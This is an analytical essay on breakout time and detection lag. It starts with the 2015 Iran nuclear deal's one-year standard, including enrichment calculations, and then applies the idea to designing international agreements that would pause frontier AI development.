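# Breakout time and detection lag in agreements to pause AI development

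## Breakout time in nuclear arms control and the Iran deal's one-year standard

A pause agreement is an agreement between states to halt or cap the development of more capable AI for a period. Any party might cheat, and the agreement can survive that only if the others notice and respond before the cheating party gains an advantage they cannot undo. Arms control specialists met the same problem with nuclear weapons, and they call the time a violator would need to gain that advantage "breakout time". The term is best known from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The American negotiators wanted those limits to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

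Breakout time is the time a violator needs, from its decision to cheat, to reach a stated decisive capability, meaning the level at which it is too late for rivals to restore their position. In the nuclear case analysts usually put that level at enough material for one weapon. For AI, writers put it in quite different places, and a breakout time means little until its author says which. Detection lag is the time from the start of a violation until another party has evidence it is willing to act on, which can come a good deal later than the first suspicion. Response time runs from that evidence until a countermeasure takes effect. A pause agreement can survive cheating only if

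detection lag + response time < breakout time.

The response window is breakout time minus response time, which is the longest detection lag that still allows an effective response. If breakout takes twelve months and a response takes eight, the other parties have four months to notice. If a response takes fourteen months, even instant detection comes too late.

Breakout time is measured from the decision to cheat, while detection lag is measured from the first act that breaks the rules. Any lawful preparation in between, such as constructing buildings, hiring staff or buying equipment, uses up breakout time without creating a violation to detect. An agreement that permits a lot of preparation therefore has less margin than subtracting detection lag from breakout time suggests.

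A violator can rely on speed or on secrecy. In an overt breakout, it breaks the rules openly at declared sites, for example by expelling the inspectors. In a covert project, it uses hidden sites or, in the AI case, hidden chips to avoid detection. Detection lag is close to zero in an overt breakout, but it may be the longest interval of all in a covert project. An agreement can therefore have no margin against a covert project even if it has ample margin against an overt breakout.

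In AI, a violator mainly has to acquire compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips. Because chips differ in speed, they often convert to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used data-center chip) that would supply the same compute. A training run is the long computation that forms an AI model from data. It produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute.

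Nuclear weapons illustrate well how breakout time compares with detection lag, because progress towards them is physical and can be measured in kilograms of material and numbers of machines. It is unclear whether the comparison can be made as neatly for AI. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thinks some important steps in AI could conceivably take hours or even seconds while the most dangerous ones take months or more, but he adds that nobody knows yet.

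### How the calculation works

A uranium bomb needs uranium in which about 90 percent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent. Iran enriches it with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) at very high speed to concentrate the lighter isotope. The same machines make fuel for power reactors, which needs less than 5 percent uranium-235, so a country could also use a civilian enrichment plant to make bomb material. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the common definition of breakout as the time a country would take to produce enough of this material for one bomb.

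The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, uses a unit called the significant quantity to define "enough" material. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives the agency's definition as roughly the amount of material at which one can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive from it. For highly enriched uranium (20 percent and up), this is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. The figure allows for processing losses. It is not a critical mass, and a skilled designer could use less. At 90 percent enrichment, 27.8 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so the many accounts that give the significant quantity as 25 kg of highly enriched uranium understate it by about a tenth.

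Enrichment effort has a unit too, the separative work unit (SWU). A plant takes in a mass of feed, F, and splits it into product, P, and depleted waste, W, which the industry calls tails. The work is the gain in total "value" across the split:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream and V is the value function, whose standard form appears in Glaser (2008), *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*:

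V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows towards both ends of the scale, so purifying in either direction counts as work. Physicists derived this form by requiring that a machine's output in SWU not depend on the concentration of the material inside it. This makes it convenient to estimate breakout time in years by dividing the work needed for a bomb by the work the machines do in a year.

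Producing 1 kg of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3 percent, requires (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails, by conservation of mass and of uranium-235. The value function gives V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, so the separative work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU. A significant quantity takes 27.8 times as much work, roughly 5,360 SWU, and about six tonnes of natural uranium.

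The JCPOA let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. Glaser puts the design behind it, the P-1, at 2 to 3 SWU a year, but the IR-1 performed much worse in Iran, and a usual working figure is 0.9 SWU a year. At that rate, the permitted plant could do 4,554 SWU a year and would need 14.1 months to produce one significant quantity. At 2.5 SWU, the output Glaser's model gives for a P-1-type machine, the same centrifuges would need about five months. American officials had reasons to trust the lower figure. The Arms Control Association points to more than a decade of IAEA reports on the IR-1, and to a New York Times report that the United States kept its own linked set, or cascade, of IR-1s to test its assumptions.

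The deal also let Iran keep a stockpile of 300 kg of UF6 enriched to 3.67 percent, which shortens the breakout time. The stockpile contains 202.8 kg of uranium, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*. Enriching each kilogram to that level takes 4.66 SWU, so 944 SWU of the work is already done. About 4,415 SWU remain, or 11.6 months of work. This rough estimate is within a couple of weeks of the official claim of at least one year. It leaves out the time Iran would need to rearrange its cascades for higher enrichment and the centrifuges that would break along the way, either of which could push the total past twelve months. It also leaves out any extra centrifuges Iran might install during the dash, which would reduce the total.

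Even a modest stock of low-enriched uranium matters this much because most of the enrichment work comes early in the process. The table applies the formula, with tails again at 0.3 percent, to stocks that each contain 25 kg of uranium-235.

| Enrichment | Mass of uranium | Work already done | Share of total | Work left | Time left with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 681 kg | 3,170 SWU | 59% | 2,190 SWU | 5.8 months |
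| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 SWU | 89% | 570 SWU | 1.5 months |
| 60% | 41.7 kg | 5,225 SWU | 97.5% | 135 SWU | 11 days |
| 90% | 27.8 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% | none | none |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because a plant has to process tonnes of uranium to reach 3.67 percent, discarding most of it, while the last step, from 60 to 90 percent, handles a load that two people could lift. A state that stockpiles 20 or 60 percent material has therefore done nearly all the enrichment for a bomb without having broken out, and it can describe the stockpile, perhaps sincerely, as fuel for a research reactor or as leverage in negotiations.

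### Why the negotiators settled on a year

In April 2015 the White House assessed Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Iran had been running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and held about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, many times what one bomb requires, so it needed only about 2,190 SWU of further enrichment for a bomb. Ten thousand centrifuges, each producing 0.9 SWU a year, would do that in just under three months, consistent with the White House estimate. Under the framework that negotiators agreed to that month, breakout time would be at least one year for at least ten years.

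Each of the main limits affected one term of the breakout calculation. Iran had to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kg and enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, both for 15 years, so a dash for a bomb would have to begin with nearly all the enrichment work still to do. The cap on centrifuges limited how fast Iran could do that work. *The Final Deal*, the text of the agreement published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), limits the Natanz plant to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. Another 1,044 centrifuges stayed at Fordow, the second enrichment site. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, 696 of these would stand idle and 348 would be used for research and for enriching elements other than uranium. Surplus machines went into storage under IAEA monitoring, and Iran agreed to build no new enrichment plants for 15 years. Limits on research held back more efficient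 centrifuges. Other clauses covered plutonium, the alternative bomb material. Iran had to redesign its unfinished reactor at Arak to make less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, and to forgo for 15 years the reprocessing that extracts it.

The agreement never states a one-year breakout time as an obligation. The Obama administration had set it as a goal for the talks, as the Arms Control Association's *News Analysis* of the framework reported, and negotiators worked back from it to combinations of centrifuges and material that would achieve it. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time was "a useful metric to help quantify" American aims, according to *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The metric was also unclassified, so officials could discuss it with Congress. Negotiators could use it to trade some centrifuges for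 some kilograms of stockpile and check whether the breakout time was still twelve months.

Supporters justified the length as a buffer that gave other countries enough time to respond to a dash. That is the logic of the inequality, but none of these accounts derives twelve months from an estimate of how long detection and response would take. The figure seems to reflect a judgment that a year was comfortably long for governments to act, and that Iran might accept it. Critics complained that the deal provided "only" twelve months, but the two sides had no agreed estimate of response time that could have settled whether this was too short.

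### What the figure left out

Once Iran had enough uranium gas for a bomb, it would still have to turn the gas into powder and then metal, shape the core, join it to explosives and electronics that engineers had developed separately, and fit the weapon into a delivery system, most likely a ballistic missile. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, allows several months or longer for these steps. Other estimates vary widely. When the talks ended, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need a year for everything other than the uranium, and the State Department again estimated about a year in 2022. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told Congress in 2023 that it would take "several months" and did not explain his assumptions. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated about two years from a decision to build a bomb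 to having one.

According to the Congressional Research Service, American analysts assumed that Iran could make the uranium and prepare the weapon in parallel, so the total time would be the longer of the two tracks, not their sum. Under the deal both tracks took about a year, so a finished weapon was about a year away. A separate Congressional Research Service report says that before the deal, officials told the Senate a weapon might take as much as a year, even though the uranium would have taken only two or three months. On these assumptions, the JCPOA's one-year standard hardly lengthened the time to a finished weapon, but it did lengthen the part that inspectors can watch. Without the deal, Iran could have had its bomb material within about three months and spent the remaining time on metalwork and electronics, which are easier to hide and harder to measure.

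A larger omission is the covert route. The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, where the Congressional Research Service judged that the IAEA would almost certainly detect an attempt. For that reason, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would more probably use secret facilities, an approach that arms control writers sometimes call "sneak-out". In a statement that USIP republished, Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, listed the covert path as one of four that the agreement had to block, along with Natanz, Fordow and Arak. Limits that lengthened an overt breakout still helped, because they made the declared plants useless for a quick dash and left a would-be violator with the slower and riskier task of building a second set in secret. But no one can estimate a breakout time for a hidden plant of unknown size, so the deal relied on inspection to guard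 against one. It widened Iran's reporting duties and gave inspectors a right of access to undeclared sites.

Whether a one-year breakout time was adequate depends on the detection lag. Before and after the deal, IAEA and US officials said they were confident they would catch a breakout attempt at declared or clandestine sites. That confidence is untested for clandestine sites, because neither the agency nor the US government has publicly described evidence of covert production of bomb material in Iran.

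### Disputes over the measure

Opponents of the deal focused on its expiry dates. BICOM, a British research center on Israel, argued in 2015 that most restrictions would lapse after 10 to 15 years and that breakout time would then drop almost to zero, leaving very little time to react. The Bipartisan Policy Center added that Iran could build and stockpile advanced centrifuges from the eighth year, giving it a "surge capacity" when the first limits ended. The Arms Control Association, which defended the deal, answered that controls on advanced machines would keep total capacity level through year 13 and that monitoring to year 20 would promptly expose any rapid expansion. The critics had the stronger case on breakout time, since the US government also expected it to shrink once limits began to expire in January 2026. Prompt detection reduces detection lag, but it helps only while breakout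 time is longer than the time needed to respond. The deal would still have given negotiators about a decade to agree on a successor, which is useful but less than a permanent one-year margin.

Another criticism of breakout time is that it measures what a country could do, not what it intends. The Arms Control Association raised this in 2020, after Iran's estimated breakout time had fallen over the previous year from twelve months to between three and six. Iran had announced each step to inspectors beforehand and said it would reverse them if it got sanctions relief, and the State Department saw no sign of a decision to build a weapon. It would have been a mistake to treat the shorter estimate as proof that Iran was rushing to build one. The Association also worried that the measure creates a false deadline by suggesting that others must stop a state before it has enough material for one bomb,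 which can be used to argue for military strikes. It did not want to discard the measure, and argued for combining limits on capacity with diplomacy on the reasons Iran might want a bomb. Still, intentions can change faster than enrichment capacity, so a government planning for the worst case has some reason to care about capacity even when it believes the other side's present assurances.

A state also might not risk so much for a single weapon. One untested bomb is a poor deterrent because it might not work or get through missile defenses. A state that wanted several would need more uranium and more time, which would give others more chances to notice. The Arms Control Association therefore argues that the one-bomb standard overstates the danger. The standard's defenders can reply that it should err on the side of caution, and that the world would be unlikely to wait for a third or fourth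 bomb before treating Iran as a nuclear power.

Other critics argue that the significant quantity is too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, because a competent designer needs far less. This would drastically reduce the JCPOA's margin. An eighth of the uranium quantity is 3.1 kg of uranium-235. The permitted stockpile alone contained more than twice that, and the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could have enriched enough of it to 90 percent in under three weeks. The Arms Control Association holds that a country that has never built or tested a device would probably need the full significant quantity or more, to cover waste. That seems the more realistic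 assumption for a first bomb. Still, the choice of quantity changes the estimated breakout time more than any uncertainty about the centrifuges does, and physics alone does not settle that choice. As Moore points out, smaller quantities would require the chronically underfunded IAEA to inspect more often, which makes any revision a political dispute among its members.

### Iran's breakout time since 2018

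President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. Iran at first kept to the limits, and in January 2019 the American director of national intelligence still put its breakout time at about a year. In mid-2019 Iran began to exceed the limits in steps. By June 2020 it held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to 2 to 4.5 percent, more than enough for one bomb if enriched further, and had added several hundred advanced centrifuges. As a result, estimates of its breakout time fell to three to six months. In February 2021 Iran stopped the additional monitoring the deal had introduced, and inspectors had to rely on its basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

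Iran's production of uranium enriched to 20 and then 60 percent shortened the breakout time further. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week. International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days* reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, told a congressional committee in 2023 that Iran would need about 12 days, compared with 12 months in 2018. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was "probably less than one week". These times are far shorter than the original year, as the table would lead one to expect. With 60 percent material in hand, only 135 SWU remain per bomb, and even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the JCPOA permitted could have done that in 11 days.

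By then the loss of breakout time had also become partly irreversible. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran returned to every limit in the 2015 deal, its breakout time would rise but stay below one year. Iran could ship out uranium and dismantle machines, but its engineers had learned to run more advanced centrifuges and would use them in a breakout.

On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran, and the United States joined the campaign with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. That spring, a public American intelligence assessment had found that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon". There was also little dispute about the facts of the declared program. Brundage remarked during the war that no one really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions, yet bombs were falling anyway. Israel and the United States seemed to disagree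 instead about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors are far less able to establish than the number of centrifuges in a hall.

Official estimates after the strikes give the time to a finished weapon, so they are not comparable with the one-week figure. American intelligence agencies estimated that time at three to six months before June 2025 and at nine months to a year afterwards, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026). A second, larger war, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, left the estimate unchanged, partly because American attacks concentrated on conventional military targets. The June 2025 bombing of the three enrichment plants known to be operating thus added about six months to the estimated time.

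It also ended inspections of the bombed enrichment plants, which have not resumed. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that inspectors visited some undamaged sites after an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran. Iran ended that arrangement when UN sanctions returned. In a report of November 13, 2026, the IAEA stated that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, or of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The agency estimates that the 60 percent stock would yield up to ten weapons after further enrichment. Dividing the stock by 41.7 kg per weapon gives 10.6, which fits that estimate only if the 440.9 kg is a mass of uranium; the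 Congressional Research Service labels it as UF6, which would be enough for about seven.

Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in the tunnels there, that its exact location is unconfirmed, and that the agency does not know whether it holds nuclear material. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. On November 15, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war has definitively ended and Iran's conditions are met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

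Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council on October 28 that it had identified no activity to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, and American and Iranian officials have said that enrichment has not resumed. James Acton, a physicist who has followed the program for two decades, doubts that the damage is very reassuring. In Bateman and Acton's *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he argues that the destroyed halls were many times larger than a weapons effort needs, because Iran had designed them to look like a civilian fuel program. The formula supports his argument, since about 150 IR-1s, or some 25 machines of the next design that Glaser describes, could enrich enough uranium from 60 percent to 90 percent for one bomb a year. Acton also thinks that most of the 60 percent stock is intact in the Isfahan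 tunnels, whose entrances Iran has reopened and closed again since the first strikes, and he puts the odds of an Iranian weapon within three years at 50 percent.

A breakout estimate depends on the stock of enriched uranium, the number of working centrifuges and how much each centrifuge can enrich. In 2015 inspectors could check the stock and the number of centrifuges, and they had years of records on centrifuge performance. As of November 2026, the IAEA cannot verify the stock or the centrifuges, so the estimate of nine months to a year is based on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine.

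## What breakout time means for AI

Analysts calculated Iran's breakout time from the uranium it already held, the amount and grade of uranium a bomb requires, the number of centrifuges it could run, and the output of each centrifuge. An AI breakout time has four corresponding parts. It is the shortest time in which a competent violator could get from a stated starting point to a stated finish line, given stated resources and a stated rate of progress.

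The starting point is the best model the violator can run on the day it decides to cheat. This is the agreement's ceiling, meaning the most capable model it permits, unless the violator can get something better. It might have kept weights it had promised to delete, stolen a rival's, or downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, from a country outside the agreement. The finish line is the decisive capability. Resources are the chips, electricity and skilled researchers the violator can put to work at declared or hidden sites. The rate of progress is how much closer those resources bring the violator to the decisive capability each month, which depends on the methods its researchers know and how much of their work AI systems can do.

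Breakout time T is then the value that satisfies

∫₀ᵀ v(C, R, t) dt = C_finish − C_start

where C is capability, R is resources and v is the rate of progress. In other words, T is how long it takes for monthly progress to add up to the distance between start and finish. If v is constant, T is the distance divided by v. The Iran estimate worked this way, dividing the enrichment work left to do by what the plant could do in a year. In AI v is unlikely to stay constant, because a better model is also a better research assistant. It also depends on the date t, since chips and published methods can improve while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, sets v equal to the productivity of research at the current level of capability multiplied by the square root of the compute spent on it.

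Suppose that three generations of models separate the permitted ceiling from the finish line, and that a well-equipped violator would need 12 months for the first generation, eight for the second and four for the third. Breakout time would then be 24 months. Moving the ceiling or the finish line, or changing the time needed for any generation, would change that total.

| Change to the example | Breakout time |
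|---|---|
| None | 24 months |
| Starting point: the ceiling is one generation higher | 12 months |
| Finish line: decisive capability comes one generation earlier | 20 months |
| Resources: the violator has a quarter of the chips, which halves its pace under the square-root rule | 48 months |
| Rate of progress: a leaked method makes research 50 percent faster | 16 months |

Raising the ceiling by a generation shortens breakout time by 12 months, while bringing the finish line a generation closer shortens it by only four, because each generation takes less time than the one before. If AI progress does accelerate like this, negotiators lose more breakout time by setting the ceiling a generation too high than by misjudging the finish line by the same amount.

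### Setting the ceiling by time

An agreement could freeze every developer at today's frontier, prohibit models above some level of dangerous capability, or cap the chips one organization holds and the compute it uses in one training run. A September 2026 proposal that applies the design of the Iran deal to AI treats all of these as second best. It would set the ceiling at the point from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need a set length of time to reach dangerous capability.

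Current AI models already speed up work on their successors by helping researchers fine-tune systems, improve training pipelines and explore new ideas. Each new model helps more, including those a company uses only internally. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to danger should therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80. A higher capability ceiling leaves a violator with less progress to make and better tools for making it. Even a harmless model may bring a violator so close to danger that the violator would reach it before anyone noticed. The author gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6, which they believe cannot fully automate its own improvement but would greatly speed up work on a system that can.

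The author wants the true breakout time to be at least a year, so that slow-moving institutions can react, and concedes that a year is somewhat arbitrary. Because estimates for AI will have wide error bars, the agreement should aim for an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years. The author would much rather estimate three years and have only one than estimate one year and have only four months.

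Both of those examples are errors of a factor of three. If errors that large are realistic, a two-year target could turn out to be eight months, and only the top of the range would still leave the one-year minimum. The target is also hard to reach from today's starting point. The author expects fully automated self-improvement within one to two years at the current pace. On that forecast, a freeze at today's frontier would already fall short of a target of more than two years, so the proposal also includes deleting the weights of the most advanced models and capping chips.

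All this depends on progress accelerating with capability. Gan assumes the same in his model of AI's progress from a system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that research at the end is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute, and that compute doubles every six months. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months, with the second half taking about three. Going from 60 to 80 percent of the way takes about five weeks, and going from 80 to 100 takes about three. Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the tenfold speed-up is his own assumption, so the model is not evidence that progress will accelerate. If progress slowed instead, because each advance was harder to find than the last, the proposal's rule would still work and would permit a higher ceiling.

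The AI Futures Project's own plan for a pause, Plan A, takes nearly the opposite approach. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race but pause only in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. A violator would have expert-level AI to do its research from the first day, so its breakout time would probably be short. The plan therefore needs quick detection, and has inspectors count chips, audit data centers and confine training runs to audited clusters. The September author accepts slower detection and wants a lower ceiling to compensate.

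### Candidate finish lines

The September proposal treats two capabilities as dangerous. One is fully automated self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. The other is the ability to carry out mass-casualty attacks, for example by helping someone create and release a new virus.

Automated self-improvement makes sense as a finish line because nobody can say how fast a violator would move beyond it. But reaching it would not in itself give a state power over its rivals. The violator would still have to turn faster research into something it could use, which would leave rivals an unknown amount of time to respond. The line may also be hard to identify if AI takes over research one task at a time, and governments could argue for months about whether a system had crossed it.

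A model that can help make a virus for a mass-casualty attack would add little to the power of a government that already has nuclear weapons, but a small group or anyone who obtained leaked weights might gain a great deal from it. Rivals could not undo the harm by restarting their own AI programs. This capability might also arrive before automated self-improvement, since it requires expertise in fewer fields. If either capability counts as decisive, breakout time is the time needed to reach whichever comes first, and the risk from terrorists could determine the limits in an agreement that states designed to restrain each other.

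Another option is to define the finish line as overtaking a rival that has paused. In Gan's main example, a follower begins six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower catches up after 12 months. Whether this is decisive depends on how much a temporary lead matters. Gan points out that if the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited out a full 36-month pause, the follower would overtake the leader's frozen models, but the leader would restart and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The same violation therefore has a breakout time of 12 months if overtaking is decisive, but fails if the finish line is being first to build that AI.

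For equal rivals, the choice of finish line determines whether there is any breakout time. Suppose both have paused at the same capability and passing the other is decisive. Any secret progress then puts the violator over the line, so breakout time is zero. Subtracting the response time leaves a negative response window, which means even instant detection comes too late. Gan likewise finds that no finite amount of monitoring would deter cheating in this case. But it seems implausible that a model with one extra week of work would settle a contest between great powers. The result seems a better reason to reject this finish line than to conclude that equals cannot make an agreement.

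For equals, Gan instead uses a lead of a set length, such as the progress a full-speed program makes in its first 12 months, and he derives a formula for how soon a violator would gain it. He does not claim to know how long a lead would be decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives some idea of what an irreversible lead would involve. Katzke and Futerman examine the argument that a state must race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the first to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this would require military capability to improve extremely fast or in a sudden leap, since rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects. The AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

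Of these, a lead too large to reverse is the closest to what "too late" means in the definition of decisive capability, but it is also the hardest to identify in advance. When a lead becomes irreversible depends on the violator's models, on whether submarines and missiles would survive an attack, and on how quickly rivals can restart their own programs. Negotiators could instead use automated self-improvement as the threshold, since it would come earlier and be somewhat easier to observe. This would be cautious as long as no state could gain an irreversible lead without automated self-improvement.

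### How far the uranium analogy holds

The September author takes the comparison with uranium from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which compares mining and enriching uranium with fabricating chips and training models. Both chains are long, expensive and possible to monitor, and both end in something with safe and harmful uses. Sastry and colleagues admit that the comparison is inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing, and the material it processes is data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) repeats the comparison in support of an international agency.

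A loose fit between nuclear technology and AI need not matter much. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, finds that writers use them for several purposes that do not rely on similarities between the technologies. Breakout time seems to be one such purpose, since it requires a start, a finish, resources and a rate, none of which depends on chips resembling uranium. It matters more whether those four parts behave similarly in both cases.

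The September author says they do not, because enrichment is linear and AI progress accelerates. Enrichment is linear in the quantity of uranium, since a second bomb's worth takes as much work as the first if both start from the same material. Jim Walsh used this fact in Council for Livable World's *Jim Walsh on Iran Negotiations for Reuters Blog* (2014) to argue that measuring breakout time to two bombs instead of one, which he considered a more realistic minimum, would double Iran's breakout time.

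Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early, and the last steps take very little. *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), from the American security think tank JINSA, estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for eight bombs within one month but only 12 within three. This is presumably because Iran already held enough uranium close to weapons grade for the first eight, while the others would have to start from a lower grade. AI progress has a similar shape in Gan's model, where the first fifth of the way takes nearly ten of the 18 months. The similarity is only suggestive, because his capability index has no physical unit and numbering its steps differently would change the curve.

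The Iran deal is therefore a better precedent for the proposal than its author claims. Its cap on enrichment was in effect a limit based on the time remaining to reach weapons grade, since it ruled out material that was short of weapons grade but needed little more work. However, the later stages of enrichment go faster because there is less material to process, not because the centrifuges work faster, and a formula gives the remaining work exactly. AI development speeds up because a better model makes the research itself more productive, by an amount that nobody knows beforehand.

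Other differences cause more trouble. AI has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 25 kg for uranium-235. The nearest candidate is a limit on training compute. *Is a pause enforceable*, Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of their 2026 paper on verification, compares eight treaty proposals and lists the FLOP threshold in each. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics, but algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so even a threshold that governments agreed on would soon be out of date.

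Model weights have no nuclear counterpart. Sastry and colleagues observe that knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because a state also needs the material and practical skill. Someone with published weights and moderate expertise can skip the expensive training. A single theft or release could therefore move a violator from far behind the frontier to the frontier, like acquiring a stock of 60 percent enriched uranium overnight. Weights can be copied quickly, whereas the irreversible gains in knowledge that the Arms Control Association (2024) blamed for part of the fall in Iran's breakout time came from years of operating machines.

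The resources are also much harder to restrict. The JCPOA could cap centrifuges tightly because Iran had no large civilian need for more. AI chips have many ordinary uses, so any realistic agreement would leave many of them in use. The chips also give off no radiation, which makes them harder to find at borders and rules out many of the methods nuclear inspectors use. Sastry and colleagues see some advantages for monitors. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, so monitors could ignore nearly all the rest. They warn that this could change if developers learn to train large models on linked gaming chips.

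Finally, several countries have built nuclear weapons, and analysts have a fair idea from their experience of how much material and effort a bomb takes. No state has gained a decisive advantage from AI, so analysts have no past case to help them check estimates of how far a state still has to go.

### A number nobody can measure

These differences raise the serious objection that a treaty cannot rest on a number nobody can measure. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges, and the United States could run the same type to check its output. But no test shows how many months separate a permitted model from a decisive one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to predict when companies might build superintelligence, and that the possible automation of AI research complicates all forecasts. Governments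 would be tempted to choose whichever estimate suited them. One that wanted to keep building could claim that breakout would take four years, while a worried rival could claim six months.

A treaty need not specify a breakout time. The JCPOA's negotiators used the one-year standard only to choose limits that inspectors could check. An AI agreement could state its obligations in terms of chips, training compute and named models, so inspectors would never have to measure breakout time. But someone would still have to work out how many chips correspond to a breakout time of a given number of months, and for AI that conversion is uncertain.

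A wide margin can make up for some of the uncertainty. A three-year target protects a one-year minimum if estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of three. If they could be wrong by a factor of ten, the same minimum would require a ten-year target, which few governments would accept. The September author gives no reason to think that three is the right factor. Acceleration makes errors about the finish line matter less. In Gan's model, moving it from 100 percent back to 80 shortens breakout time by only about three weeks. Misjudging the starting point, or how much AI speeds up research, would matter far more.

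Regularly revising the limits can deal with change. The September author wants overseers to be able to lower the ceiling quickly if, for example, someone leaks a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review compute thresholds at least once a year, because technical change can make them too loose or too strict. Some revision would be needed even if everyone complied. In Gan's example, compute keeps growing during the pause, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though neither side improves its models. But overseers can react only to changes they know about, and a violator would keep its best methods secret. Lowering the ceiling would also mean giving up systems that people already use, so the parties would probably argue over each revision when breakout time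 was already shorter than they had planned.

The objection therefore holds against a treaty that makes a breakout time binding, but not against negotiators who use a rough estimate to choose other limits. Margins and revisions can make up for an imprecise estimate when the errors are moderate and the changes are visible. They help much less if the ceiling is set where progress is already fast, because an error of a few months could then use up the whole response window.

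### What capability evaluations can contribute

Capability evaluations, standardized tests of what an AI system can do, are AI's closest equivalent to measuring enrichment grade. The most relevant ones test whether AI can do AI research. PostTrainBench, for example, measures how well a system can improve an open-weight model's performance. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 percent in September 2025 and that its Opus 4.6 led with 23.2 percent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By August, Locus, a system that the company Intology runs on the newer Opus 5, had reached 44.7 percent. Intology says that the benchmark's creators verified its results and checked for cheating.

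A fourfold rise in scores like these in less than a year suggests that AI is taking on more of the work of improving AI, which is the premise of the September proposal. Overseers could also use the scores to decide when to revise the ceiling. An agreement might require a review whenever a permitted system passes a certain score, and the parties could check whether one had without agreeing on a forecast.

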